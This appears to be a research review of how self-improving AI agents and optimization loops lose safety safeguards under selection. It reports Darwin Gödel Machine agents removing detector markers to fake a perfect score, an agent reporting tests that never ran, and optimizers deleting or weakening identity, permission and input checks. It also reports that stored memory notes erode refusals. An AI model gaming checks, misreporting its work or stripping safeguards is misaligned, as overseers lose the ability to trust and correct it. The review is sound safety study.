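Qwen3-30B misused logins in 2 of 200 runs when the prompt kept AUTH and at least one other safeguard, in 9 of 40 with AUTH alone, and in 89 of 200 without AUTH. The model solves few ordinary AppWorld tasks, but it does not seem to have tried other people's passwords whenever it ran out of ideas, because it used up its 15 steps in most runs under every prompt, including the original.

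AUTH seems to matter so much because it puts the owner's name next to the password. In the earlier password study by So and colleagues, this worked better than a general rule. A planted-deletion loop run with DeepSeek cannot detect this effect, because DeepSeek treats AUTH and VERIFY as interchangeable.

The Qwen results have limited practical meaning because nobody would choose a model that fails 95 per cent of its tasks. Results for a cheaper model that does the tasks well but follows fewer of the rules would matter more, but the experiments don't include such a model.

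### Making the safety text read-only

The simplest remedy is to stop the loop from editing safety text. In four loops, So and colleagues tested this with DeepSeek, which wrote its own edits and was asked to make the agent cheaper. Before each evaluation, a program reset the credential rules and the line naming each note's owner to the parent's wording. It discarded the 16 candidates that had no other changes.

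All four final prompts kept the original safety text, and they solved 72.5 per cent of fresh ordinary tasks. The three loops with a greedy gate and no protection averaged 60 per cent, and the starting prompt solved 40 per cent. Protecting the text therefore did not visibly reduce performance, though with only three or four loops in each group the difference could be noise. The final prompts caused no misuse under DeepSeek, but under Qwen3-30B they caused it in 1.9 per cent of runs, compared with none for the starting prompt. New text outside the protected part, such as the tip against extra account checks in one of these prompts, may explain the increase, but nobody tested it separately.

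When the safeguards hurt performance a lot, protecting all of them would too. In the three-step service, So and colleagues therefore made only CONFIRM read-only. All six loops stayed protected while the gate deleted other safeguards that hurt performance, and the final prompts solved about 95 per cent of ordinary tickets, against 100 per cent for the greedy loops. This works only if somebody knows in advance which safeguard matters, and that depends on the executor. For Qwen3-30B, DRYRUN alone was also enough.

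### Removing each safeguard in turn

A gate can also measure redundancy directly. The margin-aware gate starts with the greedy rule. If an edit changes safety text, the gate also tests the new prompt with each safeguard removed in turn. It accepts the edit only if each of these shortened prompts allows misuse in at most 5 per cent of 30 trap runs.

Suppose the prompt has AUTH, VERIFY and CAUTION, and the program proposes deleting AUTH. The remaining prompt is safe as it stands, but removing VERIFY as well would leave only CAUTION, which lets through 17 per cent. The gate should therefore reject the deletion of AUTH, whereas the 120-run veto would accept it.

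With this gate, none of the six AppWorld loops ended unprotected, while five of the six greedy loops did on the same random numbers. The final prompts solved 37 per cent of ordinary tasks, about the same as the greedy loops' prompts. The check needed 1,228 trap runs over the six loops, about as many as the 120-run veto, and it kept more safeguards in all six. It wasn't exact, because 30 runs are too few to measure a rate near 5 per cent. A shortened prompt with a true misuse rate of 10 per cent passes 18 per cent of the time, and four of the six final prompts had a margin of 1.

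In the three-step service, the gate kept every loop protected by keeping three safeguards, but success on ordinary tickets was 65 per cent, 35 points lower than with the greedy loops. Some loss is unavoidable with this rule because it requires a spare safeguard, and spares use up steps in that service. CONFIRM alone can't pass, however well it works. Making CONFIRM read-only lowered success by only about 5 points, but it left no spare.

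This gate doesn't protect the wording of a rule. In three loops where DeepSeek wrote the edits, it rejected only 1 of the 17 candidates that passed the greedy test, and all three final prompts had a weakened VERIFY. A weakened rule passes if the other rules make up for it whenever one is removed. The three final prompts solved 56 per cent of ordinary tasks, below the averages for the greedy and read-only loops, but led to misuse in only 0.8 per cent of runs under Qwen3-30B.

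So and colleagues also considered having a language model reject any edit it judges to weaken a safeguard. On DeepSeek's edits, this check would have stopped all seven accepted relaxations. On GEPA's rewrites, it would have mostly blocked stricter rules and let the dangerous log-in template through.

Testing with the weaker model from the start is safest if one knows which model that will be. When So and colleagues ran the removal check under Qwen3-30B instead of DeepSeek, the check accepted no deletions, and the final prompts were identical to the starting prompt.

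### Projections to 64 and 200 generations

Eight generations is short for a system that might run for months. To project longer runs, So and colleagues chained each gate's estimated probability of accepting each deletion in AppWorld. The table gives the projected probability that a prompt is unprotected.

| Gate | 8 generations | 64 generations | 200 generations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy | 63% | 100% | 100% |
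| Significance test | 0.3% | 19% | 77% |
| Greedy, veto on 120 extra trap tasks | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Greedy, each safeguard removed in turn | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Under the significance test, eight times as many generations initially carry about 64 times the risk of losing protection. This would be expected if the loss takes two unlikely acceptances, because the chance of two rare events grows roughly with the square of the number of attempts. A margin of 2 therefore delays the loss considerably but doesn't prevent it indefinitely. The 120-task veto keeps the prompt protected, but the average margin settles at 1, and projected misuse under Qwen3-30B reaches 22 per cent by generation 64.

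Larger batches speed up the loss here too. In a separate simulation, the risk of loss under the significance test at generation 64 was 1 per cent with 20 tasks per batch, 16 per cent with 40 and 75 per cent with 120.

Shawn's gate is a betting test, and it is stricter than the significance test. It starts with a stake of 1, multiplies it by 1.5 for each task that only the new version solves, and halves it for each task that only the old version solves. It accepts the edit if the stake reaches 20, which takes eight wins in a row, compared with five for the significance test. In the simulations, a test of this kind reduces the AppWorld risk at generation 64 from 21 to 1 per cent, but it also accepts a genuine gain of 7.5 points only 2 per cent of the time. It helps less in the three-step service, where it reduces the risk from 84 to 71 per cent, because the deletions there are real gains.

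The risk in that service hardly rises after generation 64, and with the significance test it is still 84 per cent at generation 200. The loops that still have CONFIRM probably lost the other safeguards first. With only CONFIRM left, the agent has enough steps for nearly every ticket, so deleting CONFIRM gains too little to pass the test.

All these projections assume that the tasks and the acceptance probabilities stay the same for hundreds of generations. The AppWorld projections also rely on gains that did not carry over to fresh tasks, so the figures for large batches describe a gate that overfits its own tasks.

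### Limits and failed predictions

So and colleagues chose two environments to show how gates respond to deletions, each with one kind of harm and four written safeguards. A deletion matters only when the executor would do harm without the rule, and strong models often don't. In AgentDojo, a benchmark of attacks hidden in the data an agent reads, four attacks succeeded in 6 of 240 runs without any safeguard. In a simulation with made-up private records, the agent leaked none in 72 runs because it checked permissions and removed private details without being told to.

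Planting whole deletions also leaves out rewording, which is how DeepSeek usually damages safeguards. The acceptance rates could be lower than those for edits that an optimizer writes in response to a failure.

So and colleagues recorded 177 predictions before the relevant tests. Of these, 113 held, 49 failed, 9 held in part, and 6 could not be scored. Of the 14 tests behind the main claims, 7 held. Of the other seven, three results went in the predicted direction but fell short of the threshold, two effects were stronger than predicted, and two gates that check for harm did worse than expected.

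So and colleagues predicted early on that selection would remove safeguards in AppWorld. They worked out the explanation based on drift only after that prediction failed on a second sample. Their simulator predicts single AppWorld decisions no better than each gate's average acceptance rate does. Their account of selection has firmer support, because they predicted the effects of cost and batch size in OpsSim before running the loops.

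## The Darwin Gödel Machine and code refinement: safeguards written as program code

So and colleagues planted their deletions in prompts, where each safeguard was written in plain English. Many of an agent's safeguards are ordinary code, such as a function that rejects malformed input or a line that logs each command the agent runs. Such code rarely refers to harm, so an optimizer model has to infer that a line is there for safety.

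### An agent that rewrites its own program

*Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) describes a coding agent that improves itself by editing its own Python code. (They are not the Zhang and Hu of *Agentic Context Engineering*.) The name comes from Jürgen Schmidhuber's Gödel machine, a theoretical system that changes itself only after proving that the change will help. The Darwin version tests its changes on a benchmark instead of requiring a proof.

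The Darwin Gödel Machine starts with one agent that has two tools, one for running shell commands and one for viewing and overwriting files. In each iteration, OpenAI's o1 reads the log of a task the agent attempted and proposes one improvement. The agent then uses Claude 3.5 Sonnet (New), a model from October 2024, to make that change to its own code. The two models therefore share the optimizer's job, and Claude was also the executor on SWE-bench, a benchmark of real bug reports from open-source projects. Over 80 iterations, the share of SWE-bench tasks solved rose from 20 to 50 per cent.

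No acceptance gate compares a new agent with its parent. If the new agent runs and can still edit code, it joins an archive, whatever its score. The score matters when the system draws the next parent, with a probability proportional to

w = 1/(1 + e^(−10(α − 0.5))) × 1/(1 + n)

where α is the share of tasks the agent solves and *n* is the number of its working children. A childless agent that solves half the tasks has a weight of 0.5, and one that solves a fifth has a weight of about 0.05, so the system draws the first about ten times as often. An older version with its safeguards intact remains available, but the system may seldom return to it. An archive can also leave good versions unused, as happens with correct repairs to authorization programs.

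### Six tests that never ran

When its context grew very long, Claude sometimes stopped calling its tools and wrote imaginary calls and results as text. In one log, it reported that six tests of the web framework Django had passed in 0.001 seconds, but it hadn't run any of them. Sakana AI, which developed the system with researchers at the University of British Columbia, adds in *The Darwin Gödel Machine* that the invented results stayed in the agent's context. The agent later treated its code as having passed.

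Zhang and colleagues had the system try to stop agents from inventing tool calls. They ran 150 iterations and scored each agent on only three SWE-bench tasks, reasoning that an agent that invents tool calls in one task will probably do so in others. Whenever a tool really ran, the agent's program inserted special markers around the record in the log. If those markers also appeared in text that Claude had written itself, Claude was imitating a tool call. An agent could earn up to one point per task for avoiding such imitations. If there were none, it could earn up to one more for using tools in every call to Claude. The final score was the average over the three tasks.

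Zhang and colleagues hid the detector's code from the agent while it modified itself, and they told it not to change the markers.

### The agent with a perfect score

One agent, node 114 in the archive, scored the maximum of 2.0 after only two modifications, but it still invented tool calls. Its second modification replaced the marked log entries with a structured record of each tool's name, input and result. The comment in the new code reads "Use structured format instead of text markers". Claude then had no markers in the log to copy, so its invented calls no longer contained the markers the detector searched for.

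The edit broke an explicit instruction, and the comment shows that the editor knew it was replacing markers. It is less clear whether the editor knew their purpose. It could not see the detector, the new log kept all the information in the old one, and a programmer tidying the code might well prefer the structured version. Zhang and colleagues print the code change but not o1's proposal for it, so the idea may have come from either model.

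There is some evidence that models removed markers deliberately. Zhang and colleagues found that agents gamed the score more often when they could see the detector's code. If every removal had been an accident of tidying, seeing that code should have made little difference, or even led the editor to leave the markers alone. But the paper gives no rate for either condition, and an agent that can see a detector also has more ways to break it by accident.

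The Darwin Gödel Machine paper doesn't report how many agents removed the markers either; it describes one case. Sakana AI writes that this happened "in some cases", while "in many instances" the system found genuine remedies. The researchers could trace the false successes to the edits that produced them because the archive records every change.

Node 96 scored 1.67 without gaming the detector. Its ancestors improved the logging so that it caught more invented tool calls, then tried several remedies, including deleting a call from Claude's text when no tool had run. The same pair of models, evaluated by the same score, strengthened the monitoring in one lineage and disabled it in another. The models' safety training didn't reliably protect the monitoring, and anyone who deployed the top-scoring agent would have chosen node 114.

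The rule for selecting parents excludes agents with a perfect score. If Zhang and colleagues kept that rule in this run, node 114 had no descendants. But the rule wouldn't have excluded an agent that removed the markers and scored 1.9. *Auditing Harness Tampering in Self-Improving Agents* (2026) points out that such systems pass modified components on to later versions, so failures of this kind can accumulate.

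Cheating doesn't always accumulate as agents are rewritten. *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents* (2026) reports that it became rarer in a lineage of agents selected on a numerical grade. On 38 programming problems outside the selection benchmark, the first agent gamed the score in 55 per cent of cases, a later one in 39 per cent and a still later one in 32 per cent. An agent designed by people did so in 39 per cent. The paper doesn't identify which rewrites caused the fall.

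The markers in the Darwin Gödel Machine were also an unusual safeguard, because the score depended directly on them. Removing an input check from a program seldom brings such a large or immediate reward.

### Ten requests in a row

Programs can lose their defences during revision even when no score rewards the loss. In *SCAFFOLD-CEGIS*, Chen, Bian and colleagues (2026) gave language models 24 small Python and Java programs that already had complete defences. The programs did jobs such as checking logins, querying databases and opening files. Each went through four separate chains of ten revisions, with requests to add features, make the code faster, strengthen its security, or improve it in some unspecified way.

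In the first experiment, with GPT-4o, 43.7 per cent of the 96 chains ended with more vulnerabilities than they started with, according to Semgrep, a scanner that searches code for known dangerous patterns. The share was 52.8 per cent when the request was for new features and 28.6 per cent when it was for better security. The last two figures are approximate at best, since neither corresponds to a whole number of chains out of 24.

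In a second experiment, Chen and colleagues counted only serious vulnerabilities and used three other models. Chains worsened in 4.2 per cent of cases for DeepSeek-V3, 6.2 per cent for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 10.5 per cent for GPT-5-Nano.

These numbers don't measure how often safeguards were lost, because a model that adds a feature can introduce new faults without removing any existing check. To look for lost defences, Chen and colleagues had Claude Opus 4.5 review each program before and after its ten revisions. They counted a chain as degraded if the reviewer found more security defects at the end, including missing checks and weakened error handling. The table gives the results for GPT-5-Nano under several kinds of protection, with 96 chains for each.

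| Protection | Worse according to Semgrep | Worse according to the reviewer | Lines added or deleted |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 11.5% | 12.5% | 71,998 |
| Security advice in the prompt | 9.4% | 10.4% | 54,263 |
| Tests must pass | 10.4% | 22.9% | 40,977 |
| Semgrep must find nothing new | 0% | 20.8% | 71,348 |
| Both tests and Semgrep | 0% | 12.5% | 39,590 |
| Chen and colleagues' full system | 0% | 2.1% | 58,216 |

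Requiring a clean scan removed all the damage the scanner could detect, but the reviewer found more damage than with no protection. Chen and colleagues suggest that the model may treat a clean scan as proof of safety and attempt larger rewrites. Their count of changed lines doesn't support this, since it is almost the same with and without the scanner. The rise from 12 chains to 20 may also be chance, because a gap that large would appear about one time in eight even if the scanner made no difference. The safer reading is that the scanner did not protect defences it doesn't recognize.

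### What the scanner missed

Chen and colleagues checked three examples by hand, which happen to be a deletion, a weakening and an override. Asked to "simplify the code", the model deleted `validate_user_input`, which checked user input before it reached a database. The program still used parameterized queries, which pass a user's text to the database as data so that it can't run as a command. The scanners Semgrep and CodeQL reported nothing new. This is a masked deletion in program code, since the parameterized queries still block the most obvious attack.

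In the second example, the model was asked to improve performance, and it replaced specific error handling with an empty block that silently discards errors. In the third, it was asked for an administrator shortcut, and it left the permission check in place but added code that bypasses it.

The first two cases look like oversight, or like a judgment that the check wasn't worth keeping. Nobody had mentioned safety or rewarded the model for removing defences, and a function that seems to duplicate another is an obvious thing to cut when simplifying code. DeepSeek's output gave a similar reason in So and colleagues' loops, where it described identity checks as "redundant". The shortcut is different because the request itself came close to asking for a bypass, though a careful programmer would still have checked that the person using it was an administrator.

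Chen and colleagues don't report how many of the degraded chains involved a deleted check. The 12.5 per cent figure includes both lost defences and new defects, and it depends on one language model's judgment. They call the measure a trend indicator and rely more on differences between methods than on the absolute rates.

### Telling the model what to keep

The full system first lists the parts of the program that matter for security, which Chen and colleagues call anchors. It looks for functions with names such as "validate", "sanitize" or "auth". Because checks may have other names, it also traces back from risky operations, such as database queries, to the functions that guard them. The model then revises the program with these anchors as constraints.

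Each revision has to pass the tests, add no new Semgrep findings, stay within a size limit and keep the essential anchors. If it fails, the system gives the model the reason and lets it try again. If every attempt fails, the system keeps the previous version. The reviewer found more defects in only 2 of 96 chains (2.1 per cent), compared with 12 under the combined test-and-scanner gate, a difference unlikely to be due to chance. The drawback is that the system completed only 77 per cent of the requested revisions.

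One of Chen and colleagues' partial versions gave the model the list of anchors but rejected nothing. The share of chains that Semgrep judged worse fell from 11.5 to 2.5 per cent, whereas general security advice in the prompt had lowered it only to 9.4. The comparison is imperfect because this version presumably ran on a different number of chains, since 2.5 per cent isn't a possible share of 96. It still suggests that GPT-5-Nano would keep the defences when told which lines they were, and that it often failed to identify them without the list. The paper doesn't give the reviewer's results for this version, so it may have done less well on the losses that Semgrep misses.

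Information about the anchors didn't always stop the model from violating them. Its violation rate was still 16 per cent in the full system, though Chen and colleagues don't say what this is a percentage of. Some violations may have been harmless, since a check that only looks for a function's name will report a violation when the model renames the function.

### Would a sentence about harm have survived?

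Safety training probably does less to stop a model from removing a log marker or an input check than from removing a sentence such as "never use another person's account", but none of these studies tests this. A test would need the same optimizer model to edit the same safeguard written as code and as a sentence, with both versions having the same effect on the score.

The main reason to expect models to treat the two differently is that a safety rule written as a sentence names the harm. To see that `validate_user_input` prevents harm, a model has to follow the data from the form to the database, and the purpose of a log marker is even less obvious. Simplifying code is also routine work that programmers value.

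*Refusal Evaluation in Coding LLMs and Code Agents* (2026), a review of refusal tests, offers some indirect support. It cites an unpublished benchmark by its own authors, in which thirteen coding models refused nearly all requests for harmful information in prose but complied much more often when the matching request was for a working program. The gap between the refusal rates ranged from 4.5 to 71.8 percentage points across models. Safety training therefore seems to carry over imperfectly from prose to code. But those requests were openly malicious, unlike a request to simplify code.

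The difference may depend more on how familiar the safeguard is than on whether it is code. Roesner and Kohno (2026), in *Reflections on Trusting Trust, Revisited*, found that Claude Sonnet 4.5 kept a standard security check on by default in one self-modifying agent but not in two others, although switching it off raised the score in all three. In one of those two, the model flagged the unsafe rule, but the rule survived. Almost any programmer would recognize that check, whereas the Darwin Gödel Machine's researchers invented their own markers, and only an instruction not to touch them suggested that they mattered.

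## Editors that write correct repairs which the selection rule ignores

An archive of earlier versions, like the Darwin Gödel Machine's, can restore a lost safeguard only if the system goes back to the right version. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Must Survive Self-Improvement*, studied what happens when it doesn't. In 22 of 48 long runs, selection by old scores stuck with an unsafe program while a correct one sat unused in the archive. (This is a different Zhang from the one behind the Darwin Gödel Machine.)

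Zhang and colleagues' programs are short pieces of Python that carry out protected actions, such as writing to a folder or using a tool that needs somebody's approval. A language model, which they call the editor, rewrites these programs. The programs run as ordinary code, so there is no executor model whose own caution could hide the loss of a check, as happened with DeepSeek.

Each test is a stream of requests mixed with events that change who may do what. The test environment records every protected action, whatever the program reports. A program counts as safe if it takes no unauthorized action. To count as fully correct, it must also do all the permitted work, so a program that refuses everything is safe but not fully correct.

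Zhang and colleagues asked the editors either to lower the cost of running the program or to make the code clearer. Both requests included the full safety contract, which sets out what the program may do in each situation, and required the editor to preserve it. The gate in their study tested authorization directly, whereas GEPA's gate in So and colleagues' runs measured only task success.

### A permission remembered too long

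In one task, a program acts for people who hold tokens, digital passes that stand for a permission. Asking the permission service whether a token is valid adds 12 units to the program's total. Asking for the token's version number adds one unit, as does performing the protected action. The original program checks validity with the service before every action, so four actions add up to 52 units.

To save money, an editor can have the program store the service's first answer with the token's version number. Before each later action, the program fetches only the version number and reuses the stored answer if the number hasn't changed. Four actions now cost about 20 units. This is also correct under the original rules, because changing a token's permission also changes its version number. The edit passes every test, and a careful reviewer would probably approve it.

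Then the service introduces delegated permission. Suppose a team leader passes her access on to a contractor, and the company later revokes hers. His access lapses too, but nobody has changed his token, so its version number stays the same. The optimized program compares the two numbers, which match, and keeps acting for him. The original program queries the service, which denies the request, and stops.

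Security engineers have long distrusted this kind of shortcut. The Shostack + Friends Blog (2005) quotes Saltzer and Schroeder's principle that designers should be skeptical of any plan to gain speed by remembering the result of an authority check, and should update remembered results whenever authority changes. The editor's program did update its remembered results, but only for the kind of change that existed when the editor wrote the program. DeepSeek's conditional account check, by contrast, was already a bad rule when DeepSeek proposed it.

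Zhang and colleagues tested a second new dependency, in which the service can raise a resource's classification above the token's clearance, again without changing the token.

### How the three editors differed

Qwen3 Coder, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol each produced 24 histories. For four generations, a new version had to pass every test. Zhang and colleagues then revealed the new dependency, which had appeared in none of those tests, and checked the programs without changing them.

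Of GPT's 24 programs, 22 took unauthorized actions. None of Sonnet's did, but most of them failed to do permitted work. All of Qwen's programs and all 72 unedited originals stayed correct. The GPT result was stable across two batches. Zhang and colleagues found seven unsafe programs in the first eight histories they ran and 15 in the next 16.

A separate experiment under unchanged rules had the opposite result, which is evidence against calling GPT the careless editor. In that experiment, each editor produced 66 histories of 12 generations on tasks about user consent and tool approval.

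| Editor | Unsafe at some point, rules unchanged | Unsafe at the end, rules unchanged | Unsafe when the rules changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 Coder | 45 of 66 | 33 of 66 | 0 of 24 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 39 of 66 | 0 of 66 | 0 of 24 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 of 66 | 0 of 66 | 22 of 24 |

With unchanged rules, the gate used only half of the tests for the first three generations, so faulty programs could pass. But when the rules changed, every program had already passed the full set, which must have removed many of Qwen's mistakes.

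GPT seems to have understood the contract best and relied on it most. In the consent task, its programs cut costs by 75.8 per cent without a single unauthorized action, while Qwen's correct programs saved 25.1 per cent. A program that saves little probably still asks the service often, so it is less likely to fail when the rules change. Zhang and colleagues don't offer this explanation, and it doesn't cover Sonnet, which saved as much as GPT on consent but erred towards refusing when the rules changed. Still, GPT's 22 failures look like a result of thorough optimization, and they aren't evidence that it valued the permission check less than the other editors did.

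### Repairs that nobody ran

After the change, Zhang and colleagues gave every editor the new contract and the new tests, then continued the histories for six more generations. When the editor revised the current program and the gate tested the result, every running program was safe from the next generation on, and all 72 histories ended fully correct, with GPT fixing the programs it had written.

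In other branches of the same histories, the system chose from an archive of all earlier versions. When it used the score each version had earned when it was tested, 22 of the 72 branches ended unsafe. The system selected an unsafe program 132 times over the six generations, and in 123 of those cases a new proposal that passed the current tests was available.

An archive is involved in two choices, which version to run and which version the editor should revise. Zhang and colleagues varied them separately.

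| Tests that decide what the editor revises | Tests that decide what runs | Ended unsafe, of 72 | Ended fully correct, of 72 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old | Old | 22 | 32 |
| Current | Old | 22 | 32 |
| Old | Current | 0 | 72 |
| Current | Current | 0 | 72 |

When the selection rule used old scores, giving the editor a sound program to revise made no difference. Once the rule used current test results, no unsafe program was ever put to use, even though the editor started from an unsafe version 46 times. Re-testing raised the number of test runs per history by a moderate 23 per cent.

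### A hundred edits with old scores

Zhang and colleagues tested whether existing search systems have the same problem. They used OpenEvolve, an open-source tool that evolves programs, and three unmodified functions from the Darwin Gödel Machine that choose parents, update the archive and compute scores. GPT and Sonnet produced 48 histories, separate from the 72 above. The new dependency appeared after eight edits, and the search continued to 100 edits.

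Selection by old scores kept the same 22 unsafe programs in use through the hundredth edit, although the archive for each one also held a correct alternative. All 22 were in GPT's histories. In one history, GPT wrote a cached-permission program at the third edit. Its stored score was 0.108, but it scored zero under the new tests. GPT wrote correct versions at the ninth and thirteenth edits, yet selection by old scores kept returning the third-edit program.

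Zhang and colleagues then went back to the twentieth edit, re-tested every stored program, replaced the old scores and feedback, and let the search continue to the sixtieth edit. In the history just described, the system switched to the version from the thirteenth edit before the editor wrote anything new. All 48 refreshed histories ended fully correct on the tests used for selection.

A set of independent tests, which neither the editor nor the selection rule saw, had longer chains of delegation and more tangled sequences of requests. On these tests, 3 of the 48 refreshed programs were unsafe and 2 others failed to do permitted work. With old scores and the same number of edits, 25 were unsafe.

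The selection tests missed a fault in one of the remaining three. Sonnet's program stored a separate decision for each request but only one version number for all of them. After permissions changed, a check on request A updated the shared number, so request B's old decision looked current and the program acted on it. A test that repeats one request at a time won't find this fault, because it appears only when a different request is checked between the permission change and the repeat.

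A run can also become unsafe again after a repair. In one long run with GPT, the selected program was correct on the independent tests at the 20th edit, unsafe at the 63rd, correct at the 68th and unsafe at the 93rd. The selected program was different each time, so the archive wasn't stuck. The editor kept writing new versions, some with faults that the selection tests couldn't detect.

Sonnet had trouble on another task, built around Casbin, a real policy engine that decides who may do what. Selecting by old scores kept an unsafe program in 12 of 24 histories, and selecting by current tests removed all 12. The task evidently affects which editor's mistakes are preserved.

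Old scores aren't always misleading. Ding, Tong and colleagues (2026), in *Re-executing Coding-Agent Evaluations*, re-ran 1,929 recorded evaluations from the Darwin Gödel Machine's archive. The best agent still ranked first, the full system still ranked above its two reduced versions, and only 1.2 per cent of the recorded verdicts disagreed with the new majority verdicts. But those agents were fixing the same bugs under essentially the same requirements. A score becomes outdated when the requirements change, and re-running the old tests wouldn't show that.

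The experiment is partly artificial, because Zhang and colleagues wrote the rule that picks which program to run and took only the search from existing systems. But they found a similar rule in the code of SICA, another self-improving coding agent, which picks its next starting version from recorded results and doesn't update them for new requirements. *Harnesses That Improve Themselves* (Shah and Kathrotia, 2026), a survey of agents that rewrite their own software, recommends re-testing archived versions whenever safety policies change.

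### Keeping a program that has just failed

Stale scores aren't the only way to preserve a failure. In each generation, the gate tests the current program and two proposals. Let A_g be the set of those three that pass in generation *g*, and w_g the program that runs afterwards. The usual rule is:

w_g = the best program in A_g, if any passes; otherwise w_(g−1)

This rule accepts nothing that fails the gate, but the current program is one of the three being tested. If all three fail, the rule rejects the proposals and leaves the current program running, even though it has just failed the safety gate.

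Other systems use similar rules. *ESCROW* (2026), a method for maintaining the skills of business agents, keeps the baseline when no candidate passes its gate. *Mi-Memory* (2026), a memory system for personal assistants, restores its best earlier strategy if the current one falls too far behind. This helps against an ordinary decline, but if the rules had changed since the best strategy earned its score, restoring it could bring back the same problem.

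Zhang and colleagues compared keeping the current program with falling back to the original. They collected 42 programs that had become unsafe under unchanged rules, and had GPT and Sonnet each write two proposals for every program. Both of GPT's proposals failed for 6 programs, and both of Sonnet's failed for 8. Keeping the current program left all of these unsafe. Falling back made all of them safe, which was certain in advance because the original program was correct by design and the rules hadn't changed. The more useful finding is that even strong editors, told exactly what was wrong, sometimes need more than one attempt.

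Weaker editors can need many more attempts. In the 198 histories with unchanged rules, the system ran an unsafe program in 346 generations after the full set of tests came into use. In each of those generations, all three candidates failed and the system kept the same code. Qwen accounts for 345 of the 346 generations.

An old program is safe to fall back on only if it passes the current tests. Zhang and colleagues took the latest version that had passed the old tests in each of the 72 histories with new dependencies. Of these versions, 20 were unsafe under the new rules and 15 were wrong in other ways. In another experiment, a new requirement invalidated every stored program, including the original. Pausing is the only safe choice then, and in this case the pauses were short because 23 of the 24 histories had a correct program after one generation and the last had one after two.

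### Revising the broken version or the original

On the same 42 failures, an editor's success at repair depended on which program it was given to revise. Zhang and colleagues ran the editors for six generations, having them revise either the current, broken program or the original each time. In both cases, the editor saw the results of every test, and the current program stayed in use if no revision passed. Devstral 2, GLM 4.7 Flash and Qwen each worked on the failures they had produced, while GPT and Sonnet worked on all 42.

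| Editor | Unsafe after revising the broken program | Unsafe after revising the original | Unsafe after revising the broken program, with fallback to the original |
|---|---|---|---|
| Devstral, GLM and Qwen | 14 of 42 | 1 of 42 | 0 of 42 |
| GPT | 0 of 42 | 0 of 42 | 0 of 42 |
| Sonnet | 1 of 42 | 0 of 42 | 0 of 42 |

The first row mostly reflects Qwen's results, and Devstral repaired its programs from either starting point. A weaker editor apparently keeps the faulty logic it inherits and adjusts the surrounding code. When it can see the original, it also has a working example of the check it needs to restore.

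Devstral repaired one program by adding a single comparison. The original program stored a user's consent and reused it if the action, the number of remaining uses and the expiry date were all still valid, without checking whether anything had changed since the user agreed. In one test, the user withdrew consent after two of four requests to publish something, and the program carried out all four. Devstral made the program compare the version number stored with the consent against the current one. The repaired program carried out the two permitted requests and refused the others.

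The repaired version also cost more, 50 units on that test instead of 16, because it asked the user each time. The selection rule picks the program with the lowest cost among those that pass. If no test had covered withdrawn consent, the broken version would have won by a wide margin, even though the editor had written a repair.

### Editors who knew the contract

None of these editors was deciding whether to drop a safety rule. Zhang and colleagues gave them the contract, told them to preserve it, and showed them which tests had failed. GPT's cached-permission programs obeyed the rules in force when GPT wrote them. Restraint would not have led it to protect against a kind of permission that didn't exist yet, except perhaps as a general reluctance to store the result of a safety check.

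The repairs aren't evidence of restraint either, since the editors had been asked for them. They show that an optimizer can restore lost safety when it has a clear requirement and a failing test, much as Claude could turn Gallego's bare danger warnings into rules. If a gate measures only task success, the editor gets neither, and a correct repair that makes the program slower would probably lose to the unsafe version. The unsafe program would then keep running even if the editor had repaired every fault it caused.

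In the largest study, with Devstral, GLM and Qwen, the wording of the request mattered even when the editors could see the contract. When the editors revised the current version each time, 48 of 72 consent programs ended unsafe if the request was to lower costs, compared with 30 if it was to make the code clearer. DeepSeek had also weakened safeguards more often when So and colleagues asked it for a cheaper agent. But in a small follow-up with Qwen, all six consent programs ended unsafe after a request for clarity and three of six after a request for lower costs, so the effect of the wording isn't settled.

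Full testing from the first generation worked better than any choice of wording. In the largest study, it left all 288 programs fully correct and 43 per cent cheaper to run than the originals. With lighter testing for the first three generations, the cost-cutting editors saved 61 per cent, but only 193 programs were fully correct, so some of the extra saving came from wrongly skipped checks. Testing cost more than the optimization saved if each version handled only one batch before the next replaced it. At a hundred batches per version, the total cost, including testing, was 37 per cent below that of the original.

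These programs are small, and Zhang and colleagues wrote the tasks, the contracts and the correct originals themselves. They also tried a more realistic setting, simulated airline and retail customer service, where a language model talks to customers and the editor revises how much of the conversation the model sees and its notes on how to work. There they tested what the model does after a customer withdraws permission for a change. It never proposed the change immediately afterwards, but after four further exchanges on other matters it did so in 42 of 224 cases before any editing and in 40 of 224 after six generations of editing. Optimization therefore neither caused the fault nor removed it.

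## Agents that write their own skills and memories from experience

The editors in Zhang and colleagues' study could damage a permission check only by rewriting the program that contained it. Many agents instead improve by writing down what worked after a task and reading that note before the next task of the same kind. A new note can override the safety clauses in the original instructions, even though the clauses themselves are unchanged.

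### How an agent stores a lesson

Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *On Safety Risks in Experience-Driven Self-Evolving Agents*, describe the process in general terms. (The lead author is not the Zhao who had GPT-4.1 optimize prompts on HarmBench.) When the agent finishes a task, the system has a record of its steps, τ, and some feedback, r, such as a user's rating. It condenses the two into a short entry, E, and adds the entry to a memory, M. When a new task x arrives, the system looks up the few entries that seem most relevant, M(x), and puts them in the prompt with the task. The agent's output is then

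y = π_θ([x; M(x)])

where π_θ is the language model with weights θ. The weights never change, so everything the agent has learned is in the text of M(x). An offline system builds its memory once from a fixed set of tasks, while an online system keeps adding to it during use. Some systems save a whole procedure, called a skill, in a file that the agent opens when a task seems to need it.

Suppose the furniture shop's assistant keeps notes. A customer who has just moved gives her order number and postcode, gets her address changed within a minute and leaves a five-star rating. The assistant writes, "When a customer has moved, change the delivery address at once and confirm by email." The note accurately describes what pleased her but leaves out the identity check. The assistant now reads this note as well as the sentence about the postcode, and the next person to report a move may be the thief.

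The model that writes a note acts as the optimizer, and the model that later reads it acts as the executor. In most of the experiments below, one model does both. A cautious writer might decline to save a harmful procedure or might include a safety check in the note. As with rewritten prompts, a later rise in harm could come from either role.

### Refusals lost after fixing bugs

*Your Agent May Misevolve* (Shao, Ren and colleagues, 2025) tested SE-Agent, a coding agent that distills strategies from its past attempts. The researchers ran it with Qwen3-Coder-480B for three rounds on SWE-bench's bug reports, then gave it RedCode-Gen, a set of requests for harmful software. Without the strategies in its prompt, the agent refused 99.4 per cent of the requests and fulfilled 0.6 per cent. With them, it refused 54.4 per cent and fulfilled 20.6 per cent. The remaining quarter counted as neither a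 refusal nor a success.

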